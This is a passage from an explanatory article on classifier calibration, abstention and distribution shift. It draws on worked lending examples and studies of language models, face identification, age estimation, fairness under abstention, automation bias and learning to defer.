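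The right answer to a familiar kind of question can depend on the population. The same age and occupation imply different incomes in different countries, so a single score can't be calibrated for all of them. Cruz and colleagues therefore stated in the prompt that the person was a US resident surveyed in 2018.

Researchers who study distribution shift in language models usually don't try to determine what was in the pretraining text. They either treat an input as unfamiliar if it differs from their own calibration data, or remove information from the input and check whether confidence falls.

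### Certified abstention on new tasks

Saeed and colleagues took the first approach with two open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The familiar tasks included sorting news articles by topic and answering science questions. One unfamiliar task was sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Without further training, the larger model's accuracy fell from 91 percent on familiar tasks to 55 percent on these messages, where its ECE was 0.40. Fine-tuning on the familiar tasks and temperature scaling cut the ECE to 0.13 but hardly changed the accuracy.

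They then set abstention thresholds for a 10 percent error rate, using a binomial bound on labelled data from the familiar tasks and two other tasks. The table shows results from 27 tests, one for each pairing of nine shifted datasets with three training runs.

| Rule | Qwen3-0.6B: coverage | Qwen3-0.6B: tests above 10% error | Qwen3-4B: coverage | Qwen3-4B: tests above 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
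| Highest option probability | 43% | 15 | 56% | 5 |
| Learned uncertainty score | 38% | 5 | 56% | 3 |
| Conformal set with a single label | 54% | 14 | 74% | 9 |

The learned score also uses the gap between the top two options and the number of options, which probably helps when a threshold set on four options is applied to 77. None of these rules guarantees anything for an unseen shift. On the bank messages and a set of financial tweets, even the most confident 5 percent of the smaller model's answers were wrong 30 to 60 percent of the time, so no confidence threshold could have met the error target at useful coverage. For a 5 percent error target, thresholds set on familiar data alone made the models abstain on almost every shifted input.

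Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from some lists, so every remaining option was wrong. With the learned score, the larger model abstained on only 17 percent of these questions. Adding distance from the familiar data to the score didn't make the error control more reliable. An earlier study found a similar result for CIFAR-10 images.

### An output layer that uses similarity and distance

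Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, builds distance into the output layer itself. The method replaces e in the softmax function with a number that depends on nearby training examples:

probability of class i = (2 + q)^(d × z_i) / Σ_j (2 + q)^(d × z_j)

The method finds q by going through the training examples from nearest to farthest and counting how many in a row have the predicted class and were labelled correctly by the model. The value d is 1 for an input very close to a training example and falls to 0 for one farther away than any labelled case.

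Suppose the ordinary loan applicant has logits of 1 for repayment and 0 for default. If q is 3 and d is 0.5, the probability of repayment is 5^0.5 / (5^0.5 + 1), or 0.69. For the novel applicant, d is 0, so both classes get 0.50 despite the logit of 7. The borderline applicant also gets 0.50, but a lender can use d to tell the two apart.

Schmaltz trained such layers on top of language models, for example to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and then tested them on social media posts. The method was more reliable than existing softmax-based calibration methods on inputs unlike its training data, and it still accepted a useful share of familiar inputs. It needs the model's internal features and labelled examples, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only text.

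### Removing evidence from the input

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested whether a model's confidence falls when it has less evidence. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first from up to 18 still frames and then from 6. Its median stated confidence was 0.9 both times. Ortiz concludes that the model can't recognise when it lacks evidence, and reports the same failure for token probabilities.

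The abstention results are less discouraging. With all the frames, one confidence threshold cut the error rate from 24 to 9 percent while the model answered 64 percent of the questions. With 6 frames, the same threshold still gave a 9 percent error rate, but the model answered only 54 percent of the questions. At least for this model and this loss of evidence, confidence fell on enough questions to keep the error rate steady, even though the median didn't show the drop.

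Another approach is to check the evidence separately from the model's confidence. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) have a language model break a scientific claim or question into conditions that must hold. A second model then scores how strongly the available text supports or contradicts each condition. Accuracy varied only modestly across six language models, and abstaining when confidence was low reduced errors substantially.

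The system's confidence score has a weakness because it uses only the largest gap between support and contradiction among the essential conditions. Suppose the answer to a medical question depends on two conditions, and the text strongly supports one but doesn't mention the other. Under its rules for answering questions, the system answers "yes" with high confidence, although half of the evidence is missing. The system would abstain if the score used the smallest gap instead.

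## Why do decisions about people produce so many unfamiliar and borderline cases?

A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Its records contain outcomes only for the people it approved, so its next model learns only from them. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) described this in *The Selective Labels Problem* using the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and content moderation.

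### Mistakes that past approvals can't reveal

The loan model approves applicants whose predicted probability of repayment is at least 0.8, which is about 11 percent of them. Suppose 10,000 people apply, including 500 self-employed people to whom the model gives a probability of 0.6, although 90 percent of them would repay. The lender refuses all 500, so a test on its approved loans includes none of them and can show perfect calibration. A default loses four times as much as a repaid loan earns, so each refused loan would have earned, on average, 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5 times the profit on a repaid loan. Across all 500, the lender has unknowingly given up the profit on 250 repaid loans.

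If the model had instead given them 0.9 when only 60 percent would repay, the lender would have approved all 500 and seen 200 defaults. The lender can therefore learn from past approvals that a model is too optimistic about a group, but not that it is too pessimistic. The novel applicant at (8, 2) gets a loan, so the lender will eventually have evidence about applicants with very high incomes, though it may lose money in the process. The model refuses the applicant at (4, 8), who has a high income and very high debt, so such people will stay unfamiliar however long the lender operates.

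*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) reports that the US online lender LendingClub issued 53,367 loans in 2012 and rejected 337,277 applications. LendingClub funded none of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660, so no test on its loans could measure a model's errors about those applicants.

The range of possibilities can be very wide. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7 percent, if everyone the bank refused would have repaid, to 61 percent, if they would all have defaulted. Processing more applications in the same way wouldn't narrow this range.

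Mansouri narrows the range of possible rates by assuming a limit on how far the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases with the same features. If that limit is a factor of two, and we ignore the features for simplicity, the 4.2 percent default rate among accepted applicants implies a rate between 2.2 and 8.1 percent among refused ones, and between 3.0 and 6.5 percent overall. But the bank can't tell from its records whether two is the right limit. Since it refused the applicants it thought most likely to default, the true factor could be larger.

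Lenders often guess the missing outcomes and train on the guesses, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could test it properly because they had a rare sample of loans that a lender had approved at random. They found that reject inference could improve a model only modestly. Correcting the estimate of the model's performance helped more, and their results suggest that a lender could raise profit by about 8 percent by using the corrected estimate to decide how many applicants to accept.

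Approving applicants at random supplies real outcomes but loses money. A loan to an applicant like the ordinary one, with a 0.73 chance of repayment, loses on average 4 × 0.27 − 0.73 = 0.35 times what a repaid loan earns, so 100 such loans lose as much as 35 repaid loans earn. Choosing which outcomes to collect can reduce the number needed. Mansouri hid known repayments and then recovered about 16 percent of them, picking those that most affected the uncertainty about a model's largest losses. This removed a median of 61 percent of that uncertainty, compared with 16 percent for a random choice. The outcomes in those experiments already existed, but a lender cannot recover the outcome of a loan that nobody made.

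The problem is worse when the person deciding knows something that the records omit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises this concern about judges. In the loan example, an officer might refuse applicants at (1, 0) who seem about to lose their jobs. The approved applicants would then repay more often than applicants at (1, 0) in general, so a model trained on them would be too optimistic about those refused. Reweighting the approved loans can't correct this, because the approved and refused applicants have the same recorded features.

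Selective labels also make comparisons between groups unreliable. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that, without further assumptions, selectively labelled data cannot determine a model's average loss or any differences between groups that depend on the true outcome. A lender could therefore report equal error rates for male and female borrowers even if its model treats one group of applicants much worse.

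### When applicants respond to the model

Suppose applicants learn that the loan model counts debt against them. The model gives someone at (1.4, 0.4) a logit of 1.2 and a repayment probability of 0.77, just too low for approval. If this person moves some debt into a partner's name, so that recorded debt falls to −0.1, the predicted probability rises to 0.81 and the lender approves the loan. The true chance of repayment may still be 0.77, at which the loan loses money on average. If the person had paid off the debt instead, the higher score might have been right. When applicants move debt this way, the people who share the same recorded features become a different mixture than before.

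*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what happens when people respond to a model and the developer sees outcomes only for those it accepts. Developers usually handle such responses by retraining, hoping to reach a stable model, one that is already the best fit to the population it produces. The paper shows that retraining on accepted cases alone can end arbitrarily far from a stable model. In its counterexample, the model has a single weight and accepts only one kind of applicant, all with positive labels. A larger weight always lowers the loss on these applicants, so retraining pushes it to the highest value allowed, whereas including the excluded applicants would have kept it smaller.

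### Changes of time, policy and population

The link between features and outcomes can change after training even if nobody changes their behavior in response to the model. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016, when the recorded default rate had risen from 15.6 to 23.3 percent. The models ranked borrowers about as well as before, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.66, but their calibration error was between 0.071 and 0.081. Shifting all the logits by one constant removed 64 to 93 percent of that error.

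A shift of about 0.5 in the logit reproduces the change in the default rate. In the loan model, it would lower the ordinary applicant's true probability of repayment from 0.73 to 0.62. An applicant scored at the threshold of 0.8 would have a true probability of 0.71, and a loan at that level loses, on average, nearly half of what a repaid loan earns. The order of the applicants wouldn't change, so a lender that monitored only the ranking would miss the problem. Shoeibi and colleagues calculated their correction from the 2016 outcomes, which a lender doesn't have when it makes the loans.

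The cause of the rise is unknown. The dataset leaves out loans that were still unresolved when its time window closed. A loan can default years before it would have been fully repaid, so the later loans in the dataset could include too many defaults. The data don't contain the dates needed to check this.

A change of policy can also hide a change in risk. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) examines US lending after the 2008 financial crisis. Banks became stricter, so the borrowers with low credit scores they still accepted were better risks in other respects, and fewer of them defaulted. But the weaker economy had made any given person more likely to default. A model from before the change predicted that 2.4 percent of borrowers with scores below 706 in 2010 would default, but 2.77 percent did.

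Different groups can change by different amounts. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 80 percent of borrowers in each of two equally large groups will repay, and then a factory closure lowers the rate to 60 percent in one of them. The overall rate is now 70 percent. If the lender lowers every prediction to match it, the model is right on average, but its predictions are 10 points too high for the group affected by the closure and 10 points too low for the other. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) finds this pattern when base rates shift by different amounts. Removing information about group membership doesn't solve the problem and can make calibration worse, because the model is then less able to tell the groups apart.

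A person can also be unfamiliar to a classifier because their combination of traits is new, even if each trait is common. Ten yes-or-no facts about a person, such as whether they rent or have children, can combine in 1,024 ways. A lender with 10,000 past loans has about ten per combination on average. With twenty facts there are over a million combinations, so most of them match no past loan.

### How much accuracy falls

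*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) measured the effect of such changes on 15 tasks by training models on some schools, regions or kinds of patient and testing them on others. The table shows how much accuracy fell for a well-tuned ensemble of decision trees on nine of these tasks.

| Prediction | What differed in the new data | Fall in accuracy, points |
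|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home-equity loan | Estimated level of risk | 22.6 |
| Person has public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| College has a low completion rate | Type of institution | 11.2 |
| Patient dies in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Child has a high blood lead level | Household poverty | 5.1 |
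| Person has diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Person voted for president | Region | 2.6 |
| Worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount, so we can't infer from their results how often shift is harmful. Among those tasks, the size of the harm varied greatly. Accuracy fell only slightly when a model was moved between US regions, but by about 33 percentage points when it was moved between schools. Accuracy on familiar data and the change in the share of each label together explained 99 percent of the variation in accuracy on the new data. Training methods designed for shift sometimes narrowed the gap between accuracy on familiar and new data, but they lowered accuracy on familiar data.

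Newer models have the same weakness. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from the same family as TabPFN and TabICL on three of these tasks. AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, and it fell most when the new data came from households at a different poverty level. They say that every model got worse on every dataset, but they also report a few negative gaps, which would mean that some improved.

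On the home-equity loans, the older models lost 22.6 points of accuracy, while the new ones lost at most 0.06 in AUROC. The two studies used different models, but the contrast fits the LendingClub result, where the ranking stayed accurate even though the probabilities did not. The contrast is weak evidence because the familiar test set had only 278 borrowers, so chance alone could change its AUROC by about 0.03.

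How the test data is split off also matters. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets. It splits some of these by entity, so that all the records from one customer, hospital or country are in either the training data or the test data. Tabular foundation models did very well on small datasets split at random, but older methods such as boosted trees beat them on data split by entity. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere has no records in the training data, so a random split would overstate how well the model would work there.

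The model that ranks borrowers best can still be poorly calibrated. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best but systematically underestimated the average probability of default. A lender using it with a fixed threshold would approve too many people. *AdapTable* (2024) found both overconfidence and underconfidence across five tabular datasets, so a lender can't assume that raising the temperature will help.

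An alarm can detect some of these failures before outcomes are known. Nguyen and colleagues try to adjust the last part of a tabular foundation model so that its predictions on a new batch of cases differ from its original ones, while it stays accurate on familiar labelled cases. If this is easy, the model is probably unreliable on that batch. On 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 existing detectors on harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. Their proof that it works assumes a very large shift, and none of the ten datasets they checked met that condition. Like PQ learning, the alarm can't detect a recession in which applicants similar to earlier ones start to default.

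### Outcomes that nobody predicts well

More data and better models don't always produce confident, accurate predictions about people. In the Fragile Families Challenge, organised by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 160 teams used detailed records from a long-running study of US families to predict six life outcomes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that the best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than a simple benchmark. The size of the error depended much more on the family than on the technique, so different methods tended to fail on the same families.

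This points to missing information about those families more than to a poor choice of algorithm. The outcomes might still be predictable from facts that this study didn't record. But anyone who has only these records should distrust confident predictions from any model.

A calibrated model with little information gives nearly every family a probability of about 0.5 if the outcome happens to half of all families, so its confidence is rightly low. If the outcome happens to only one family in twenty, a model with equally little information is about 95 percent confident, for nearly every family, that it won't happen, which doesn't help a social worker decide which families to help.

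### Face identification: the right answer may be missing

When police try to identify a face in a camera image, they compare it with a database of known faces, called the gallery. If the person isn't in the gallery, this is new-class shift. The system can still return the closest match, just as a cat-and-dog classifier can label a fox as a cat or a dog.

Whether the system returns any candidates depends on a threshold. NIST (2021), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two uses. In "investigation" the threshold is zero, so the system always returns candidates for a person to examine. In "identification" it returns only candidates that score above a threshold.

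Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches, and the person it is looking for is in the gallery in 400 of them. The system ranks the right face first in 95 percent of those, or 380 searches. With no threshold, it also ranks a stranger first in the other 620, so only 38 percent of its top candidates are right. A threshold that kept 360 of the right candidates and 6 of the wrong ones would raise this to 98 percent but discard 20 right candidates.

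A larger gallery makes a false match more likely. According to NIST, most algorithms compare the image with every face in the gallery, so a search avoids a false positive only if every wrong face scores below the threshold. If each comparison has a chance f of a false match and the gallery holds N people, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^N

| People in gallery | f = 1 in a million | f = 1 in 100 million |
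|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 12 million | over 99.99% | 11% |

A threshold that works for a town's records can therefore be far too low for a country's. Raising it reduces f but makes the system miss more people who are in the gallery. If f is ten times as high for some group, its members' risk of a false match in a gallery of 10,000 is 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent. The formula treats the comparisons as independent. NIST notes that a significant minority of algorithms don't search this way, so their error rates have to come from actual searches.

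Published miss rates also depend on which images the testers include. The 2021 report lowered every algorithm's measured miss rate by removing some images, mostly profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on walls behind the intended person. Removing them makes sense when comparing algorithms on proper portraits, but a detective with a poor camera image can't count on the same accuracy.

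### Age estimation: a limit in the middle of the crowd

Age estimation is hardest near the legal limit, and a rule about teenagers applies mostly to people near that limit. One example is Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025. Before the ban, the government commissioned a trial of the available technology. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* (2025) reports how often systems from six providers judged people to be at least 16.

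| True age | Judged 16 or over |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% |
| 13 | 38% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 16 | 86% |
| 17 | 91% |
| 18 | 98% |
| 19 | 94% |
| 20 | 96% |

If 1,000 people of each age from 13 to 17 tried to open an account, about 1,710 of the 3,000 who were too young would get through, and about 226 of the 2,000 who were old enough would be rejected. Fewer than half of the 14-year-olds would have passed if the systems had overestimated and underestimated ages equally often, so the systems evidently tended to overestimate young people's ages. A developer could partly correct that. The table also leaves out two providers that performed consistently badly at this limit, so it makes the field look better than it is. The report's text gives lower rejection rates than its table, such as 8.5 percent rather than 13.9 percent for 16-year-olds.

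The trial recommends a buffer, so that a platform accepts only people whose estimated age is well above the limit. For a limit of 16 it suggests 19, on the grounds that users aged 19 or more consistently passed over 95 percent of the time. But in the table, 19-year-olds passed only 94 percent of the time. More importantly, these rates are for a threshold of 16. Raising it to 19 would keep out more children, but it would also reject many more users who really are 16 to 19.

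A buffer is therefore useful mainly as a rule for abstaining. Biometric Update, a trade publication, quotes the trial's description of a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of the limit. With a limit of 16 and a three-year zone, a platform would accept estimates below 13 or above 19 and ask everyone else for other evidence. On a service popular with teenagers, it could have to ask a large share of new users. Some platforms run the check only on suspicious accounts, which may concentrate the difficult cases further. According to the trial, Meta typically runs it when a user tries to change their date of birth.

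The Australian Government said the trial had shown age assurance to be "practical and achievable". That judgement is hard to reconcile with the figures for face-based estimates alone, but it covered more than 60 technologies, including document checks, which can settle cases that face-based estimates can't. Identity Week, another trade publication, also reports that errors on either side of 16 are inevitable and that companies may need fall-back checks. All these figures come from the trial and don't measure how well platforms have enforced the ban since.

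The software may also be less accurate for some groups than others. The trial found no significant evidence of disparity across skin tones, but the Guardian analysed the trial's data and concluded that the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The findings could both be true, because people with the same skin tone can have different ancestry.

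### Should predictions decide about individuals?

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) argues that institutions usually shouldn't use "predictive optimization", which means predicting a person's future with machine learning and basing a decision on the prediction, as courts do with COMPAS. Vendors sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but the paper argues that a recurring set of flaws cancels those benefits. The flaws include changes in the population and the limits to predicting lives, and better technology can't easily remove them. The paper concludes that any such system is illegitimate by default, and that its developer must show how it avoids the flaws.

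They also object that a prediction doesn't determine what to do. A high probability that a defendant will miss a court date is a reason to act, but a reminder might work as well as detention. The model can't show whether it would, because it predicts what will happen and doesn't compare the effects of different actions.

The main defense of using algorithms for these decisions is that somebody has to make them, so an algorithm should be judged against the people who would otherwise decide. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made this case for bail in 2018, estimating that ranking defendants by predicted risk could reduce crime without jailing more people. Judges also work with selective labels, since they never learn what the defendants they detained would have done if released.

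Selective labels make it difficult to compare an algorithm with judges, but *The Selective Labels Problem* describes a way to do it when courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 60. The researcher has the algorithm choose 20 of the lenient judge's 80 to detain, since the outcomes for all 80 are known. If fewer of the remaining 60 fail to appear than of the strict judge's 60, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge. This works even if judges notice things that aren't in the records. It can't test whether the algorithm would be right to release any of the 20 defendants the lenient judge detained.

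The two positions are partly compatible, because a fair comparison with judges can meet part of the burden that Wang and colleagues place on developers. But the comparison supports using the algorithm only for the kinds of case it covered, in that court and period, and a better average doesn't show that the algorithm is better on unfamiliar defendants. Human judgement also isn't always the relevant alternative. A platform that doubts a user's age can ask for a document, and an agency that can't predict which families will struggle can offer help to all of them.

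## What happens to the people whose cases the classifier declines?

When a loan model abstains, the applicant still needs an answer. Whether abstaining helps depends on how long that answer takes, what happens in the meantime and how good the second decision is. Suppose a model refers 1,000 applicants to loan officers, and 800 of the applicants would repay. The model would have correctly classified 80 percent of the repayers and 80 percent of the defaulters. The officers correctly classify 90 percent of each group, but a review takes three weeks and a quarter of the applicants give up before it ends.

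| | Model decides | Loan officers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers who get a loan | 640 | 540 |
| Defaulters who get a loan | 40 | 15 |
| Lender's profit, in repaid loans | 480 | 480 |

The lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so its profit before paying the officers is the same with or without them. But 100 fewer good borrowers get a loan when officers review cases, even though the officers' error rate is half the model's. A lender that considers only its own costs when applying Chow's rule will overlook this harm.

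What happens to people while they have no decision matters as much as the delay. Here, an applicant who gives up gets no loan. A benefits agency could keep paying a claimant during a review, so the wait would do the claimant little harm, but a prisoner waiting for a decision about release stays in prison.

### How abstention can raise one group's error rate

Suppose 900 employed and 100 self-employed people apply, and the model abstains when its confidence is below 0.8.

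| | Employed | Self-employed | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident labels | 600, of which 24 wrong | 50, of which 25 wrong | 650, of which 49 wrong |
| Unsure labels | 300, of which 66 wrong | 50, of which 15 wrong | 350, of which 81 wrong |
| Error rate without abstention | 10% | 40% | 13% |
| Error rate with abstention | 4% | 50% | 7.5% |

Abstention nearly halves the overall error rate, but among self-employed people whose cases the model still decides, the error rate rises from 40 to 50 percent. This could happen if the lender's records count business loans as personal debt. The model would then predict the highest probability of default for the people with the largest businesses, many of whom repay.

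Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain the effect by giving each prediction a margin. The margin is the model's confidence, on a scale where 0 means a 50–50 guess, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. Abstention removes the margins closest to zero on both sides, so at a threshold τ

accuracy = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

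They prove that when a group's margins follow a symmetric bell curve, raising the threshold steadily improves the group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50 percent and steadily worsens it if it starts below. For example, if the margins average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1 raises accuracy from 84 to 96 percent. If they average −0.25 with the same standard deviation, that threshold lowers accuracy from 40 to 32 percent. The self-employed applicants start at 60 percent, so raising the threshold would have improved their accuracy if their margins had followed a bell curve. Their accuracy falls because their margins are lopsided, with too many confident mistakes.

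Jones and colleagues tested five datasets in which a misleading shortcut works for most examples. In one, doctors had often treated fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model could learn to look for the tube in the X-ray. Such a model fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these may be the ones nobody has diagnosed yet. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy on the worst group did not always rise. It fell on photographs labelled by hair colour, and on three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On pairs of sentences, halving coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 percent and the next-worst group's from 77 to 95 percent.

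These datasets were chosen for their shortcuts, so they don't show how common the problem is. But Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, also found it in ordinary census records. Abstaining on about a fifth of people raised a random forest's accuracy at predicting high incomes from 78 to 83 percent. The share of high earners wrongly labelled as low earners fell only for white men and rose for other groups, leaving a gap of 40 percentage points between white men and black women.

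### What it costs to equalise the groups

The lender could give both groups the same coverage. The model now decides 67 percent of employed applicants' cases and 50 percent of self-employed applicants'. Lowering the threshold for the self-employed until the model decides 67 of their 100 cases adds 17 unsure labels, about 5 of them wrong, and reduces their error rate only to 45 percent. Equalizing the error rates would be harder. A higher threshold probably wouldn't help, because the model's confident labels for the self-employed are its least accurate. To match the 4 percent error rate of the employed, the lender might have to send all 100 self-employed applicants to a loan officer, and all of them would face the three-week wait.

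Jones and colleagues had more success when they trained the model to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, instead of the average loss. The groups then had similar accuracy before any abstention, and abstention consistently improved the worst group's accuracy. This training method requires a record of each training example's group, which a lender may not have.

Lenders and colleagues make the classifier reject predictions that look unfair as well as uncertain ones. Their method finds combinations of traits for which the classifier gives unfavourable labels unusually often, such as black women in their thirties who work in management. It then compares each flagged person with the ten most similar white men and the ten most similar other people in the training data. If the share with high incomes differs between these two sets by more than 30 percentage points, the method rejects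 the prediction and shows a reviewer the comparison. In one example, the similar white men worked longer hours and many had more education, so a reviewer might keep the low-income label. In another, they matched the woman on both, so a reviewer might overrule it. The method halved the gap between groups to 20 points, but accuracy was 80 percent instead of 83. The study didn't test how well reviewers use these explanations.

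Another approach, in *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021), lets the developer choose each group's abstention rate and requires the same share of favourable decisions among the decided cases in every group. If groups repay at different rates, a lender can meet this requirement only by refusing some applicants who are likely to repay or approving some who are not. The paper also assumes that people whose cases the classifier declines get accurate and fair treatment afterwards.

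Most of these methods compare only a few broad groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises this because it can leave differences between smaller subgroups uncorrected. A lender could have equal error rates for men and women and still make far more mistakes about self-employed women.

### Prediction sets that help some groups more

A classifier can also give a reviewer a conformal set of plausible labels instead of abstaining. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps equally with cases from different groups. They had 600 people each classify 50 examples, either alone or with a prediction set. Ordinary sets contained the right answer about 90 percent of the time overall. A second version was calibrated separately for each group so that this rate was about equal across groups. Researchers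 call this equalised coverage, where "coverage" means how often the sets contain the right answer, not the share of cases a classifier decides.

The table shows how much more the sets improved the odds of a correct answer for the group that gained most than for the group that gained least.

| Task | Groups | Ordinary sets | Equalised sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | Age | 26% | 51% |
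| Occupation from a biography | Gender | 12% | 33% |
| Emotion from a voice recording | Gender | 1% | 28% |

Equalising how often the sets included the right answer for each group made the benefits less equal on every task. If the model is less accurate for one group, its sets for that group must contain more labels to include the right answer as often, and a long list is less useful. On the photographs, the largest difference in average set size between age groups grew from 0.75 labels to 3.16. With the equalised sets, people did slightly worse on photographs of older people than with no help, though the difference was not statistically significant.

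Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving all groups sets of similar size, but one of their own results counts against this. A third method produced sets of almost the same average size for men's and women's biographies, yet the difference in benefit was 34 percent.

*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides broader support for the recommendation, using language models in place of human participants. On four tasks, methods with more similar set sizes tended to have more equal benefits, and methods with more equal coverage tended to have less equal benefits. However, the method that was fairest on two of the tasks used larger sets and improved accuracy less. The language models also matched people only roughly. On the biographies, equalising coverage raised the difference in benefit from 12 to 33 percent for people but only from 7 to 8 percent for the language model.

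### Do reviewers catch wrong scores?

A technical fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test outside the laboratory. Hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool used administrative records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close them without investigating. For over a year, faulty database queries returned zeros for some inputs, so some scores were wrong.

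De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen. Staff investigated 66 percent of all cases labelled mandatory, but 57 percent of those labelled so by mistake. They overrode the other 43 percent of the wrong labels, even though overriding a label required approval.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. More than half of the investigated cases with an underestimated score led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases, which suggests that staff had judged them well. Scores that were too high showed no such clear pattern outside the top range.

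The staff could still hear the caller and look up the original records, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, but could not test this. They also leave open whether staff who started after the tool was introduced would do as well. Most of the errors in the scores were small, too.

Other experiments found much more deference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent. In a European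 Commission experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a trial in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

The choice of participants may explain part of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this kind of deference, called automation bias, and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the others used online workers with little at stake. But the radiologists were experts too. A better explanation may be that the radiologists had only the image the AI had supposedly analysed, while the hotline staff had a phone call that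 the tool had no access to. A loan officer who sees only the model's inputs and its score is closer to the radiologists' position.

Two randomised trials in child protection show that risk scores can help on average. Grimon and Mills (2025) found in *Better Together?* that giving staff access to an algorithm reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 percent and reduced the surveillance of Black children. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo found in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* fewer later reports of maltreatment and no evidence of wider racial disparities. These trials measured the overall effect of having scores, and their headline results don't show how staff responded to wrong scores.

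Abstention removes a misleading suggestion, but it can also influence the reviewer. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding unreliable predictions from clinicians undid part of the harm from wrong predictions. But clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained missed significantly more patients with the condition it was meant to detect. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. An earlier experiment with wildlife data, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), found that people did best when they knew the system had deferred to them but didn't see its prediction. An organisation therefore can't assume that its reviewers will be as accurate on referred cases as when they work alone.

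### Training the referral rule on the reviewer's errors

Chow's rule uses one penalty for every referral, but a loan officer may be good at judging small businesses and poor at judging students. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, accounts for such differences. The developer collects cases that record the features, the reviewer's decision and the true outcome, then uses them to train the classifier and the referral rule together. If referrals carry no extra penalty, the best rule is to refer a case whenever the reviewer is more likely than the classifier to be right about it.

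Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, do this by adding "defer" to the list of classes. Simply counting mistakes gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so they use a version of cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln p(correct class) − r × ln p(defer)

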